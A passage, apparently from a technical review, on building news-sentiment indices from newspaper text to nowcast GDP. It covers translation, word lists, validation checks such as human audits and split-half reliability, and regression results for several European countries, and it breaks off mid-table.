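| Sum of their scores | −8 | −20 |
| Share of the index from EU bodies or the ECB | 73% | 17% |

An index like this hypothetical Belgian one might still help nowcast Belgian GDP, because Belgium's economy moves with the rest of the euro area. But it would mostly reflect general European news, so a forecaster could wrongly conclude that local information had improved the nowcast.

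Reuters stories also usually begin with the name of the city they were filed from, so a story about Greek debt may start with "Brussels" or "Frankfurt". This opening is easy to remove before the program looks for locations. For the remaining city names, the builder can require a second word such as "Belgian" nearby, or compute the index with and without them. Reading 100 randomly chosen sentences for each country would show how common the problem is.

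### Too few sentences about small countries

The corpus of Babii and colleagues contains about 2.5 million articles from 2005 to 2022, or around 380 a day for the whole world. Only a few of those can be about the economy of Malta or Estonia.

Suppose the scores of individual sentences have a standard deviation of 0.4, and sentences about a country appear at random. The average of $n$ sentences then has a typical error of $0.4/\sqrt{n}$:

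| Average number of sentences a day | Days with no sentences | Typical error, one average day | Typical error, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| 10 | almost 0% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.40 | 0.07 |

For the smallest country, it takes 100 days of news to produce an average as precise as one day of news gives for the largest. That is longer than the quarter the forecaster wants to nowcast.

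Babii and colleagues add up each day's scores, so a day without any sentences gets a zero, just like a day of neutral news. A forecaster can tell the two apart using their separate count of sentences. In their chart of the 19 economy indices, those for the major economies clearly fall in all three recessions, but the chart uses a one-year rolling average, which hides most of the daily noise. Such an average would be too slow for nowcasting, since three months after a sudden change it shows only a quarter of that change.

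Babii and colleagues search for ten terms for the economy, including "revenue" and "investment", while Barbaglia and colleagues search only for "economy". The longer list finds more sentences, which helps with small countries, but "revenue" probably brings in many reports about single companies. In a country with one or two large multinationals, those reports could dominate the index.

Statisticians have another remedy, which is to combine the country's average $\bar{s}_c$ with the average for the whole area $\bar{s}_a$:

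$$\hat{s}_c=w\,\bar{s}_c+(1-w)\,\bar{s}_a,\qquad w=\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the sentence scores and $\tau$ is the typical size of true differences between the country and the area. If $\sigma$ is 0.4 and $\tau$ is 0.1, a country with 30 sentences a month gets a weight of 0.65, and one with 3,000 gets a weight of more than 0.99. If the small country's average is −0.20 and the area's is −0.05, the combined value is about −0.15. It is less noisy than the country's own average, but about a third of the weight is on general news about the area.

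The country's own newspapers would provide far more text. For most countries, however, that means working in another language.

### Translating the articles into English

Barbaglia and colleagues used 26 newspapers, 19 of them in French, German, Italian or Spanish. They translated the articles from these 19 papers with eTranslation, the European Commission's machine translation service, then applied the same algorithm and dictionary to all five countries.

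With translation, the countries' indices don't depend on dictionaries of different quality, and researchers can also use newer English tools. Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models*, tested FinBERT, a language model trained to classify financial text, on 588 English articles that 444 people had helped to rate. Its scores were closer to the human ratings than dictionary scores were.

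The disadvantage of translation is that the index depends on the translator's choice of words. German journalists often use "Konjunktur", which a program could translate as "economy", "economic activity" or "business cycle". FiGAS would find only the first of these, so even a correct translation can remove a sentence from the index.

Barbaglia and colleagues describe their check of translation quality as exploratory and present it in an online appendix. They could not apply FiGAS to the original articles for comparison.

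Other research on how translation affects tone scores is mixed. *Machine Translation for Accessible Multi-Language Text Analysis* (2023) found that a dictionary program sometimes detected sentiment more accurately in English translations than in the original text, probably because English dictionaries tend to be longer. The paper recommends checking translation separately for each task.

Klimin found lower agreement with GDELT's scores for translated text. For 500 articles in each of five languages, he computed the percentage of positive words minus the percentage of negative words in an English translation. The results differed from GDELT's by 2.10 to 2.64 percentage points on average, compared with 1.79 for articles written in English. GDELT's scores for these articles also come from translations, so part of the difference may come from using two translation programs. Averaging many articles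 reduces such differences if they are random, but not if one program's wording is consistently more negative.

A builder can check translations by asking native speakers to rate a few hundred original sentences and comparing the ratings with the program's scores for the translations. The sample should include sentences about the economy that the program failed to find after translation, or the check won't detect the "Konjunktur" problem.

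### Short word lists in the original language

Medina Magro and Saiz avoid translation with short word lists for German, French, Italian and Spanish, which they developed with native-speaking economists. Their method has six steps:

1. Keep the articles that mention the newspaper's own country.
2. Find sentences with a topic word, such as any word beginning with "econom".
3. Look at the five words on either side for a term that indicates an increase, such as "improve", or a decrease, such as "slow". A few words, such as "deflation", indicate a direction by themselves.
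4. Classify the article as positive if it has more increase sentences than decrease sentences, negative if it has fewer, and neutral if the numbers are equal.
5. Subtract the number of negative articles from the number of positive ones and divide by the number of relevant articles that mention the country.
6. Standardise the results with data from before Covid-19, so that newspapers have comparable volatility, and take a simple average of the four countries for the euro area.

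In the invented Italian sentence "L'economia italiana ha rallentato" ("The Italian economy has slowed"), "rallentato" comes three words after the topic word "economia", so this is a decrease sentence. If the article has two other decrease sentences and one increase sentence, it counts as negative. On a day with 200 relevant articles, of which 50 are positive and 80 are negative, Italy's score is (50 − 80)/200, or −0.15.

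The rule counts both "slowed" and "collapsed" as a decrease, so it doesn't capture how strong the wording is. But this also keeps a few very emotional articles from dominating the index.

A fixed window also works differently across languages. In German, "Die deutsche Wirtschaft ist im dritten Quartal erneut geschrumpft" means "The German economy shrank again in the third quarter". The English verb comes right after "economy", but "geschrumpft" is six words after "Wirtschaft", just outside the window. A list that contained only the stem "schrumpf" would miss it even with a wider window, because the German participle starts with "ge". The Italian example works only if the program separates "L'" from "economia". Anyone adapting the method to another language should therefore test different window widths as well as the word list.

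Working in the original language is even easier for a count index. Eunews' *Monitoring attention to inflation in the news* (2025) describes an index based on more than three million articles from the same four countries. The index is the daily share of articles that contain an inflation word, so it needs only a list of those words in each language.

Keyword lists in different languages may still select different kinds of articles. Hartley warns that differences between countries' policy uncertainty indices may partly reflect idioms and journalistic habits. Comparing changes in the indices over time is safer than concluding from their levels that uncertainty is higher in France than in Germany.

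### Does translation make nowcasts worse?

Medina Magro and Saiz compared their indices with those from *Nowcasting Euro area GDP with news sentiment* (Ashwin, Kalamara and Saiz, 2024), which used articles from 15 European newspapers, machine-translated into English. The new indices gave better nowcasts throughout the quarter. Medina Magro and Saiz conclude that translation is unnecessary and that working with the original text can improve accuracy.

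The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow from this comparison. The new indices use a different scoring method as well as a different language, so either could explain the improvement. Looking only for increases and decreases near economic words may work better than the earlier sentiment measures, whatever the language.

Separating the two effects requires four indices from the same articles:

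| | Earlier sentiment measures | Topic words and five-word window |
|---|---|---|
| Translated text | Ashwin and colleagues | Missing |
| Original text | Missing | Medina Magro and Saiz |

The top-right index would be fairly easy to build, since it only needs English versions of the short word lists. Comparing it with the index below would show the effect of translation, and comparing it with the index to its left would show the effect of the scoring method. Until someone makes these comparisons, the results show that an index can do well without translation, but not that translation makes nowcasts worse.

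The new economic sentiment and recession indices also beat industrial production, retail sales, the PMI and the European Commission's Economic Sentiment Indicator in short-term forecasts of quarterly GDP. The same method produces an inflation index when used with a different word list. That index turned down in July 2022, and inflation followed in March 2023.

### Estimating the probability of a recession

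Medina Magro and Saiz also used daily sentiment to estimate whether the euro area was in a recession. Their model is a probit, a regression that produces a probability:

$$P(\text{recession}_t)=\Phi(a+b\,\bar{s}_t)$$

Here $\bar{s}_t$ is average sentiment over a quarter, and $\Phi$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The coefficient $b$ should be negative, so that worse news raises the probability. The recession dates come from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists with a committee that dates euro area recessions.

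The model had an AUC of 0.93 on data not used to estimate it, so it would give a randomly chosen day in a recession a higher recession probability than a randomly chosen day outside one 93% of the time. Many of its recession signals could still be false alarms because recessions are rare, as with Thorsrud's Norwegian index.

The test covers only the sovereign debt crisis and the Covid-19 recession. It includes many days, but the quarterly averages for neighbouring days use almost all the same articles, so they provide little independent evidence. A quarterly average also responds slowly. Two weeks after a sudden, permanent change in tone, it reflects only about 16% of the change.

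The model gave false signals in 2019 and 2022. These were shorter and weaker than the signals in actual recessions, but a forecaster seeing the first few weeks of a signal can't know how long it will last. American newspapers also published a surge of recession stories in 2022, so using local European newspapers and different word lists did not prevent a false alarm that year.

### Cost, confidentiality and new software versions

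Medina Magro and Saiz chose their method partly to save money. Commercial translation services often charge by the character. At a hypothetical price of €10 per million characters, translating a billion words averaging six characters each would cost €60,000. Barbaglia and colleagues had a corpus of 12.5 billion words, some of them already in English. They avoided commercial fees by using the Commission's own translation service, but this still required a lot of computing.

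The builder can translate less text by searching for topic words in the original language and translating only the sentences that match. The builder has to identify the country before this step, because a single sentence may not name it.

Confidentiality can also rule out an outside translation service. Newspaper archives sell their articles under licence, and Medina Magro and Saiz point out the security risks of sending such text to another company. Running an open translation model on the index builder's own computers avoids those risks. Klimin used a fairly small version of one such model, M2M100.

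Running the model locally also prevents unexpected changes in the translations. Suppose an online service translates "Konjunktur" as "economy" until June and as "economic activity" afterwards. If 100 German sentences a day matched before the change, with an average score of −0.05, their scores summed to −5. If 20 of them no longer match and the average stays the same, the sum rises to −4, and the German economy seems to have improved when only the translation software has changed.

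As with a language model that scores articles, the remedy is to run the same year of articles through both the old and new versions before switching. Short word lists don't have this problem unless the builder edits them.

### Multilingual models

Some multilingual language models can learn from labelled examples in one language and then classify articles in another, which may remove the need for translation or separate word lists.

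Hartley trained Llama 3.1 on the English articles that people had labelled for policy uncertainty, then tested it on translations of the labelled articles into 29 languages. In every language, the model had a higher F1 score than the original keyword rule had in English.

This is encouraging, but the test articles were translated American news. A German journalist writing for German readers would use different idioms, mention different institutions and leave out explanations that an American article needs. Hartley also built indices for Bangladesh and Africa from news in the original languages, but presents them as illustrations.

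*Construction and analysis of uncertainty indices based on multilingual text representations* (Naboka-Krell, 2024) uses multilingual word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings, even in different languages. A search that starts from "uncertainty" can therefore find related words in German or Russian. In Germany, Russia and Ukraine, past values of the resulting uncertainty indices helped to predict economic activity. The study did not test whether a multilingual model improves GDP nowcasts.

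For now, someone using such a model should test it on a hand-labeled sample of local articles in each language before relying on it. If the model classifies 80% of 300 articles correctly, its true accuracy is probably between 75% and 85%. That is precise enough to reveal a language in which the model works badly, but a small difference between two languages could be due to chance.

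## Checking that an index measures economic conditions

Twelve years of GDP figures cover only 48 quarters, so a forecast test alone can easily miss a faulty index. The same period has thousands of articles and 144 monthly index values, which index builders can check for faults before using the index in a nowcast, starting with single articles and ending with the whole series.

### Reading a sample of articles

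The first check is to have people read some of the articles and compare their classifications with the program's. Baker and colleagues did this for their policy uncertainty index. After six months of preparation, teams of University of Chicago students spent 18 months reading 12,009 articles published in eight newspapers between 1900 and 2012, and recorded whether each one discussed economic policy uncertainty. The students had a 65-page guide, at least 100 practice articles each and weekly meetings with the economists. They read the articles in random order, so that a student who became stricter over time would not create a false difference between years.

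Baker and colleagues turned the students' answers into a human index and compared it with the keyword index. The two indices had a correlation of 0.86 in quarterly data for 1985 to 2012 and 0.93 in annual data for 1900 to 2010. The difference between them had almost no correlation with GDP growth (−0.02). If the keyword index had been too high in recessions, economists could have mistaken its errors for an effect of uncertainty on growth.

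The 0.86 correlation probably makes the keyword rule look more accurate than it is. The students read only articles that already contained an economy word and an uncertainty word. Baker and colleagues then turned both the students' and the program's results into indices by multiplying them by the share of all articles containing those words. Both indices therefore rise with that share, even if the students and the program disagree about which articles concern policy. Baker and colleagues mention this limitation. When Hartley built quarterly indices from the audited articles alone, the correlation for 1985 to 2012 was 0.33.

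A rough calculation shows how a shared factor could produce such a gap. Suppose the logarithms of two series have equal variances and a correlation of 0.33. Multiply both series by a third one that is unrelated to them and whose logarithm has four times the variance. The correlation between the logarithms of the products is then

$$\frac{0.33+4}{1+4}\approx 0.87$$

Hartley also scaled each newspaper separately, which may explain some of the difference.

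#### Error rates

Precision is the share of the articles selected by the program that people also marked, and recall is the share of the articles marked by people that the program also selected. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty* (Keith, O'Connor and colleagues, 2020) reports a precision of 61% to 63% and a recall of 67% to 69% for the keyword rule on labelled articles from 1985 to 2012. Hartley found a lower recall of 45% on articles going back to 1900, when newspapers may have described policy in different words.

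True recall must be lower still, because nobody audited articles without the words "uncertain" or "uncertainty". Both the rule and the audit miss Keith and colleagues' example of a sentence saying that it remains unclear whether the government will offer new hiring incentives.

Errors do the most damage when their rate changes with the economy. Here is an invented example:

| | Articles selected | Precision | Relevant articles |
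|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Recession month | 150 | 80% | 120 |

The index rises by only 50%, while relevant coverage triples. If precision were 60% in both months, the index would move in proportion to relevant coverage, and rescaling would correct its level. Because precision can differ between good and bad years, it is worth computing error rates separately for each.

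#### When readers disagree

Keith and colleagues also questioned the human labels. Only 16% of the 13,797 articles in their copy of the data had more than one reader. On those, pairs of readers agreed 80% of the time. Because 43% of the labels were positive, two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 51% of the time (0.43² + 0.57²). Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60.

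They then asked ten new readers to label 37 of these articles, to see whether the disagreements came from ambiguous writing. The new labels matched the old ones in 70% of comparisons where the original readers had agreed, and in 50% where they had not. The 50% is nearly automatic, because if one original reader answered yes and the other no, any new answer matches exactly one of them. Agreement among the new readers is more informative, and it was about the same for both groups (68% and 65%). The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ambiguous articles caused the original disagreements. It was also small, and its instructions were much shorter than the original guide.

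Ambiguity does not explain most of the keyword rule's mistakes either. Hartley found that the rule misclassified 42% of the articles the students were unsure about and 38% of those they were certain about. The fine-tuned language model misclassified 37% and 18%, respectively.

The most worrying result in Keith and colleagues is a correlation of only 0.38 between two indexes built from the same *New York Times* articles, published from 1987 to 2007. One index used keywords, and the other used a simple classifier trained on the human labels. Keith and colleagues say the low correlation raises concerns about index validity.

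However, the classifier was trained only on articles containing both an economy word and an uncertainty word, about half of which were positive. When applied to the whole newspaper, it estimated that around 40% of articles were about economic policy uncertainty, which cannot be right. Keith and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may be biased towards the share in the training data. The low correlation may therefore reflect faults in the classifier as much as in the keyword rule. Hartley's 0.33 is a better reason to doubt the keyword rule, since it comes from comparing the rule directly with human labels.

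#### Rating tone or rating the economy

For tone indices, the wording of the question put to human raters matters a lot. Shapiro and colleagues had 15 research assistants rate their 800 test articles from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). They were told to rate the tone of the language, not the economic substance, so an article expressing concern that very high GDP growth would overheat the economy should count as negative.

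That is reasonable for an index of mood, but a forecaster would want the same article to raise a nowcast. A dictionary's scores could match such ratings perfectly and still get the direction of growth wrong. Anyone building an index for nowcasting should also ask readers whether the article reports rising or falling activity, and compare the scores with both sets of answers.

### Reading the articles behind the largest moves

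A random sample may contain few articles from the months when the index changes sharply, so those months need a separate check. The builder can list the ten largest monthly rises and falls, then read 20 or 30 randomly chosen articles from each of those months. A rise is suspect if most of the articles come from one newspaper, repeat the same news agency story, are about another country or use a keyword in an unrelated sense.

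Counting the articles in the archive is a good first check because it takes only a few minutes. Keith and colleagues noticed a spike in the number of *New York Times* articles in October 1995 and confirmed that it was an artefact of the corpus.

Finding an event to explain a peak is easy, since something happens in almost every month. Hartley calls this matching ad hoc. For four spikes in the nineteenth-century index, he asked a language model whether each selected article was about the event he had named, and for each spike most were. The check is stricter if readers judge a mixture of articles from peak and ordinary months without seeing the dates, because they can't use hindsight to connect an article to a famous crisis.

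Falls in the index need to be checked differently. Only 5% of the articles that Baker and colleagues' students marked were mainly about declining policy uncertainty. The index usually falls because worrying articles stop appearing, so the remaining articles don't explain the fall. A better check is to read the worrying articles from the month before and find out why similar ones disappeared. The dispute they covered may have ended, or a newspaper may have left the archive.

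### Splitting the newspapers in two

The next check measures how much of the index is noise. The builder divides the newspapers into two equal groups, computes an index from each and correlates the two indices. If both groups reflect the same conditions, their indices should move together.

Suppose each half-index is a common signal plus an error, the errors are equally large and they are unrelated to each other. The correlation $r$ between the halves is then the share of each half's variance that comes from the signal. Averaging the halves leaves the signal unchanged but cuts the variance of the error in half. For the full set of newspapers, the signal's share is

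$$\frac{r}{r+\frac{1-r}{2}}=\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, and the result is the index's reliability. With a correlation of 0.6, the signal makes up 0.6 of the variance of each half and noise makes up 0.4. In the full index the noise falls to 0.2, so the reliability is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and a quarter of the index's variance is still noise. With a correlation of 0.3, the reliability is only 0.46, so more than half of the variance is noise. Such an index needs more newspapers or a longer averaging period.

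Ten newspapers can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and averaging the correlations over all of them avoids depending on one lucky split. The builder should also correlate the monthly changes, because a nowcast depends mostly on short-term movements, and two groups that both drift upwards for 30 years will have a high correlation even if their short-term movements are unrelated.

Splitting the newspapers by a chosen characteristic can test for a specific problem, such as political slant. Baker and colleagues compared an index from five left-leaning newspapers with one from five right-leaning newspapers. The two indices had a correlation of 0.92, which implies a reliability of 0.96 for an index built from all ten.

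Splitting the newspapers cannot reveal a bias that both halves share. Both halves use the same word list, so a badly chosen word affects both. If all the papers print the same agency stories, the formula counts any oddities in those stories as signal. For example, an index that counted the word "Christmas" would have a reliability close to 1 but be useless for measuring growth.

### Comparing the index with surveys and recession dates

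To find out what the index measures, the builder has to compare it with something other than newspapers. Baker and colleagues' index had a correlation of 0.58 with the VIX and 0.54 with mentions of policy uncertainty in the Beige Book, a Federal Reserve report on what businesses and other contacts say about the economy. When they replaced the policy words with terms like "stock market", the correlation with the VIX rose to 0.73. This rise is more convincing than either correlation alone because changing the subject of the search changed the index in the expected way.

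The obvious way to check an index of economic activity is to compare it with recession dates. In Barbaglia and colleagues' indices, tone about the economy and unemployment turned negative near the start of recessions in most countries and positive near the end.

Germany was an exception, because its economy index fell only slightly in the 2008–09 recession although output dropped sharply. Its unemployment index did slump. The tone of German newspaper coverage of unemployment was also mostly negative until 2007, when the unemployment rate fell below 9% for the first time since 1993. Before then, the level of the unemployment index probably reflected long-standing unemployment more than current growth. An index that barely moves in a severe recession, or stays negative through years of growth, needs investigating before anyone uses it. Passing this test is only modest evidence for an index,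 because most samples contain two or three recessions, and an index can fall in all of them and still give false alarms in between.

An index can be compared with surveys in ordinary times as well. The two need not match exactly because, as the San Francisco Fed (2017) points out, economic news articles generally focus on distinct events, whereas surveys measure attitudes and expectations. But a correlation near zero would be a bad sign for an index of general economic conditions.

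A very high correlation can be a problem too, because the index may add nothing to the survey. Suppose a survey has a correlation of 0.7 with GDP growth and a news index has one of 0.6. How much they explain together depends on how closely they are related to each other:

| Correlation between index and survey | Variation in growth explained by the survey | Explained by both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57% |
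| 0.9 | 49% | 49.5% |

In the second case, the index looks like a good measure of economic conditions but adds almost nothing for a forecaster who already has the survey. Something similar may have happened with manufacturing news in the study by Barbaglia and colleagues. When they fitted regressions with surveys and hard data to the whole period, the manufacturing index was not a significant predictor of GDP in any of the five countries. The European Commission's monthly survey of industrial firms may already have captured much of the same information. The overlap was not complete, however, because in a separate test of forecasts for 2007 to 2019, the index significantly improved nowcasts of British GDP even though the benchmark model included surveys.

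An index that nearly duplicates a survey can still be useful if it is available sooner. The Commission publishes its survey results after the 20th of each month, while a daily index provides some information by the 10th. To test this advantage, the builder should compare the survey with an index computed only from articles published before the survey came out.

### Changing the words, newspapers and dictionary

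Finally, the builder can recompute the index leaving out one newspaper or one keyword at a time, and then try another dictionary. If a single change makes a recession disappear from the index or adds a new one, the index depends too much on that choice.

Some changes to an index have little effect. Keith and colleagues removed an average of 449 *New York Times* articles a month that reporters had filed from foreign cities, and the correlations of their indices with the VIX rose by only 0.01 to 0.04. Adding a single search term can have a larger effect. Baker and colleagues left "tax" out of their list because the additional false matches would have outweighed the benefit of including it. One such match was a 1991 report on Treasury bond prices that mentioned tax-exempt securities but did not discuss policy.

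The builder should check whether each version of the index has a similar relationship with GDP, even if their charts look alike, because a small change can alter what the index covers. For example, the stricter thresholds that removed the link between share prices and Hartley's index of negative news also made military words up to 59% less common in the selected articles, and words about foreign countries up to 70% less common.

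#### Interest rates as good news

Changing the dictionary can reveal a fault that affects every newspaper. In Barbaglia and colleagues' monetary policy index, for example, "interest" has a positive score, so a rise in interest rates counts as good news.

A regression can correct for a dictionary that gives words the wrong sign. Suppose news of a rate rise gives the index a value of +0.5, and the regression coefficient is −0.2 because high values go with low growth. The index then lowers the nowcast by 0.1 percentage points. If the dictionary had the opposite sign, the value would be −0.5 and the coefficient +0.2, so the nowcast would still fall by 0.1 points.

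The correction works only if the fault is consistent. The index also includes sentences about "monetary policy" in general. A sentence about successful monetary policy should count as good news, but the same negative coefficient would make it count as bad news.

The coefficient also has to be stable over time. Central banks often raise rates because growth is strong, so news of a rise may coincide with high growth in one period and low growth in another. A regression may not have enough data to detect such a change. The Bank of England cut its rate from 5% to 0.5% between September 2008 and March 2009, then left it there for years. The British index varied much less after that, so the later data provide little information for estimating the coefficient.

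Someone reading a chart of an index has no regression coefficient to correct its sign. Barbaglia and colleagues link a peak in the indices for Spain, France and Italy, between the recessions of 2008–09 and 2011–13, to the European Central Bank's decision to start raising rates in April 2011. A reader who took the indices as measures of economic mood would have seen the peak as very good news shortly before the second recession.

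The builder can check how much of that peak came from the word "interest" by setting its score to zero and recomputing the index. If the peak disappears, the builder can keep the original index for regressions, but should either label the chart as news about interest rates or publish the corrected version.

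## Adding a news index to a GDP nowcast, and what it gains

Once an index has passed these checks, a forecaster can add it to the surveys and hard data that a nowcast already uses. How much it helps depends a lot on when in the quarter the forecaster makes the nowcast, because the other data arrive at different times.

### What a forecaster knows on 10 May

Suppose a forecaster is nowcasting euro area growth in the second quarter, which runs from April to June. On 10 May, the latest data are:

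| Data | Latest available | Next release |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | First estimate for January to March | Second estimate, mid-May |
| Industrial output | February | March, mid-May |
| Business and consumer surveys | April | May, after 20 May |
| News articles | 8 or 9 May | Every day |

There are no hard data about the second quarter yet, and the first figures, for April, come out between the end of May and the middle of June. The surveys cover one month of the three, and the news covers 38 or 39 of the quarter's 91 days. Economists call this uneven end of a data set its ragged edge.

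A fair test has to recreate the ragged edge, the uneven availability of recent data, for every past forecast. Barbaglia and colleagues tracked release dates so that each forecast used only figures already published. If a test gave the benchmark April's industrial output on 10 May, before its release, news would look less useful than it is.

### From an index value to a nowcast

Suppose a regression on past data gives

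$$\text{growth}=0.2+0.15\times\text{index}$$

The index is standardised, so its average value is zero. When the index is zero, the nowcast is 0.2%. When it is −1.5, the nowcast is 0.2 + 0.15 × (−1.5), or −0.025%. A nowcast this close to zero is weak evidence of a contraction, since simple models of this kind are typically off by 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points.

The effect in the toy example is realistic in size. In Bortoli and colleagues' regressions for France, which also include a business survey, a fall of one monthly standard deviation in the news index lowers the nowcast by about 0.12 points at the end of the quarter's first month and by about 0.22 points at the end of the third. The later nowcast uses three months of articles instead of one, so the index is less noisy and the regression gives it more weight.

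The coefficient usually changes when the forecaster adds other data. Suppose a survey comes out and the regression becomes

$$\text{growth}=0.2+0.07\times\text{index}+0.10\times\text{survey}$$

If the survey is at −0.5, the nowcast is 0.2 − 0.105 − 0.05, or 0.045%, up from −0.025% although the news index hasn't changed. The news and the survey tend to move together, so the original coefficient of 0.15 included some of the survey's effect.

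### Matching daily news to quarterly GDP

GDP growth has one value per quarter and a daily index has about 90. The simplest way to match them is a bridge equation, which uses the index's average over the quarter. On 10 May the forecaster first has to predict the index for the remaining days, usually from its own past values. If it averaged −1.5 over the first 38 days and the prediction for the other 53 is −0.5, the quarterly average is

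$$\frac{38\times(-1.5)+53\times(-0.5)}{91}\approx-0.92$$

With the first toy regression, this assumption about the rest of the quarter changes the nowcast from −0.025% to 0.06%.

A MIDAS regression (short for mixed-data sampling) can use the daily values that are already available, without predicting the rest:

$$y_t=\alpha+\beta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}w_k\,x_{t,k}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad w_k=\frac{\exp(\theta_1k+\theta_2k^2)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\exp(\theta_1j+\theta_2j^2)}$$

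Here $y_t$ is growth in quarter $t$, $x_{t,k}$ is the index $k$ days before the nowcast, and the weights $w_k$ sum to one. The two numbers $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ determine all the weights, however many days there are. If both are zero, every day counts equally. If $\theta_1$ is −0.051 and $\theta_2$ is zero, each day counts 5% less than the day after it, as in the San Francisco Fed's index. The Fed's economists chose that rate themselves, whereas a MIDAS regression estimates it from past GDP growth.

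*Do daily lead texts help nowcasting GDP growth?* (Burri, 2023) uses a MIDAS regression for Switzerland that takes in 120 daily values, 60 for each of two quarters, but has only five parameters to estimate. The forecaster has to re-estimate the regression every day, because the best weights for 10 May may differ from those for 10 June.

Unrestricted MIDAS gives every value its own coefficient. This works with monthly averages, which need only three coefficients per quarter, but not with daily values, which would require estimating 90 coefficients from perhaps 60 quarters of GDP. Barbaglia and colleagues use the monthly version. Bortoli and colleagues instead estimate a separate regression for the end of each month, using the average of the months available so far.

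Dynamic factor models, like the one behind Thorsrud's Norwegian index, handle the ragged edge differently. They use whichever figures are available to estimate the component that GDP, surveys and output have in common. When a new figure comes out, the nowcast changes according to how far the figure differs from the model's prediction. Forecasters call that difference "news", so a central bank's chart of how "news" changed its nowcast may not involve newspaper data.

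### A regression with everything else known that day

A news index is only worth adding if it improves on the other data available at the time. Barbaglia and colleagues therefore estimate

$$Y_t^d=\alpha_h+\eta_hS_{d-h}+X_{d-h}'\beta_h+\epsilon_t^{d-h}$$

$Y_t^d$ is GDP growth in quarter $t$, published on day $d$, and $h$ is the number of days between the forecast and publication. $S_{d-h}$ is the news index on the day of the forecast, and $X_{d-h}$ contains everything else known by then. The coefficient $\eta_h$ measures what the news index adds and can differ for each $h$. The study forecasts the 45-day flash estimate, which for the second quarter comes out around 14 August, so $h$ is 96 for a forecast made on 10 May.

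The growth rate in this equation is annualised, meaning the growth over a year if the quarter's pace continued. A quarterly rate of 0.3% is about 1.2% annualised, so the coefficients are roughly four times as large as they would be for quarterly growth.

$X$ includes industrial output, consumer prices, unemployment and six survey indices, each with at least three monthly values. The equation therefore has at least 27 coefficients, plus those for past GDP growth, but the first forecasts used only about 40 quarters of data. An ordinary regression would fit much of the noise in those quarters.

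#### Selecting predictors with a lasso

One remedy is the lasso, which Kalamara and colleagues also tried. If the predictors are standardised and uncorrelated, it shrinks every coefficient by the same amount, stopping at zero. With a shift of 0.05, coefficients of 0.12, 0.07 and −0.03 become 0.07, 0.02 and 0, so the third predictor drops out. The forecaster can then undo the shrinkage by estimating an ordinary regression with the remaining two, a step called post-lasso.

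Predictors of growth are usually correlated, however, and the lasso may drop one that matters. In the toy regression, the coefficients are 0.07 for news and 0.10 for the survey. If the two have a correlation of 0.8 and the lasso drops the survey, the news coefficient rises to 0.07 + 0.8 × 0.10, or 0.15, which makes the index look about twice as informative as it is.

Barbaglia and colleagues guard against this with a double lasso:

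1. Use a lasso to find which of the other predictors help explain GDP growth.
2. Use a second lasso to find which of them help explain the news index.
3. Run an ordinary regression of growth on the news index and every predictor that either lasso selected.

In the toy example, the second lasso would probably keep the survey because it is so closely related to the index.

With daily data, Babii and colleagues use a variant called the sparse-group lasso, which can drop all the daily values of an index together.

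### Results for five European countries

Barbaglia and colleagues tested their indices on the 52 quarters from 2007 to 2019. The benchmark used past growth, hard data and the European Commission's surveys, and each competing model added one of the six news indices. They made forecasts every 15 days, from 495 to 15 days before the GDP release.

In several countries, adding news indices cut the mean squared error by more than 20% at some horizons. The largest cuts were in forecasts one to four quarters ahead, not in nowcasts. In Spain, the indices for unemployment, the financial sector and monetary policy helped most two or three quarters ahead. In France, the gains peaked one quarter ahead and shrank quickly after that. In Germany and the United Kingdom, only the financial sector index ever gave a gain of more than 10%.

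Six indices, five countries and 33 forecast dates give 990 such comparisons, so the largest gains are probably partly due to luck. A test that combines many dates is more reliable. This table shows the results of one such test for dates within about 165 days of the release (nowcasts) and for earlier dates (forecasts). The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to news if news did not help.

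| Country | Indices that beat the benchmark in nowcasts | Indices that beat it in forecasts | p-value, average nowcast | p-value, average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| Germany | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| Italy | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0.922 | 0.003 |
| Spain | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| United Kingdom | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

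The first two columns of results show that eight indices were significant at the 5% level in nowcasts and eight in forecasts, compared with one or two expected by chance in each group. News therefore improved nowcasts about as consistently as it improved longer forecasts, but by a smaller amount. At least one date in the nowcast group falls about two weeks before the quarter starts, so not every estimate in the group is strictly a nowcast.

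The last two columns give results for the average of the six forecasts, which beat the benchmark everywhere except in Italian nowcasts. In Germany it did so even though no single index was significant at the 5% level. Averaging cancels some of the errors that differ between the six models. It also makes the forecast respond less to any single index. If one index lowers the forecast by 0.3 points and the other five leave it unchanged, the average falls by only 0.05 points. The average is the safest choice for a forecaster who does not know in advance which topic will matter.

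In Italy, the p-value of 0.922 suggests that adding news made the nowcasts worse. The Italian economy index reduced errors at some nowcast dates, but its effect over all dates was not significant (p = 0.413).

The database has real-time vintages of the monthly series only from 2011 and of GDP only from 2016, so earlier forecasts, including those for the 2008–09 recession, probably used revised figures.

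#### Forecasting the monthly data instead

Barbaglia and colleagues repeated the test for industrial output and unemployment. Within the quarter, the average forecast significantly beat the benchmark for both series in France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, but again not in Italy. Forecasters could therefore also use news indirectly, for example by using it on 10 May to predict April's industrial output, then putting that prediction in their usual GDP model until the actual figure arrives.

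### One newspaper and a business survey in France

Bortoli and colleagues nowcast French growth with an index from *Le Monde*. They started with 1.4 million online articles and kept about 195,000 that were mainly about the French economy. Their test covers the second quarter of 2000 to the third quarter of 2017. These are the RMSEs in percentage points, for nowcasts made at the end of each month of the quarter:

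| Model | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past growth | 0.393 | 0.404 | 0.404 |
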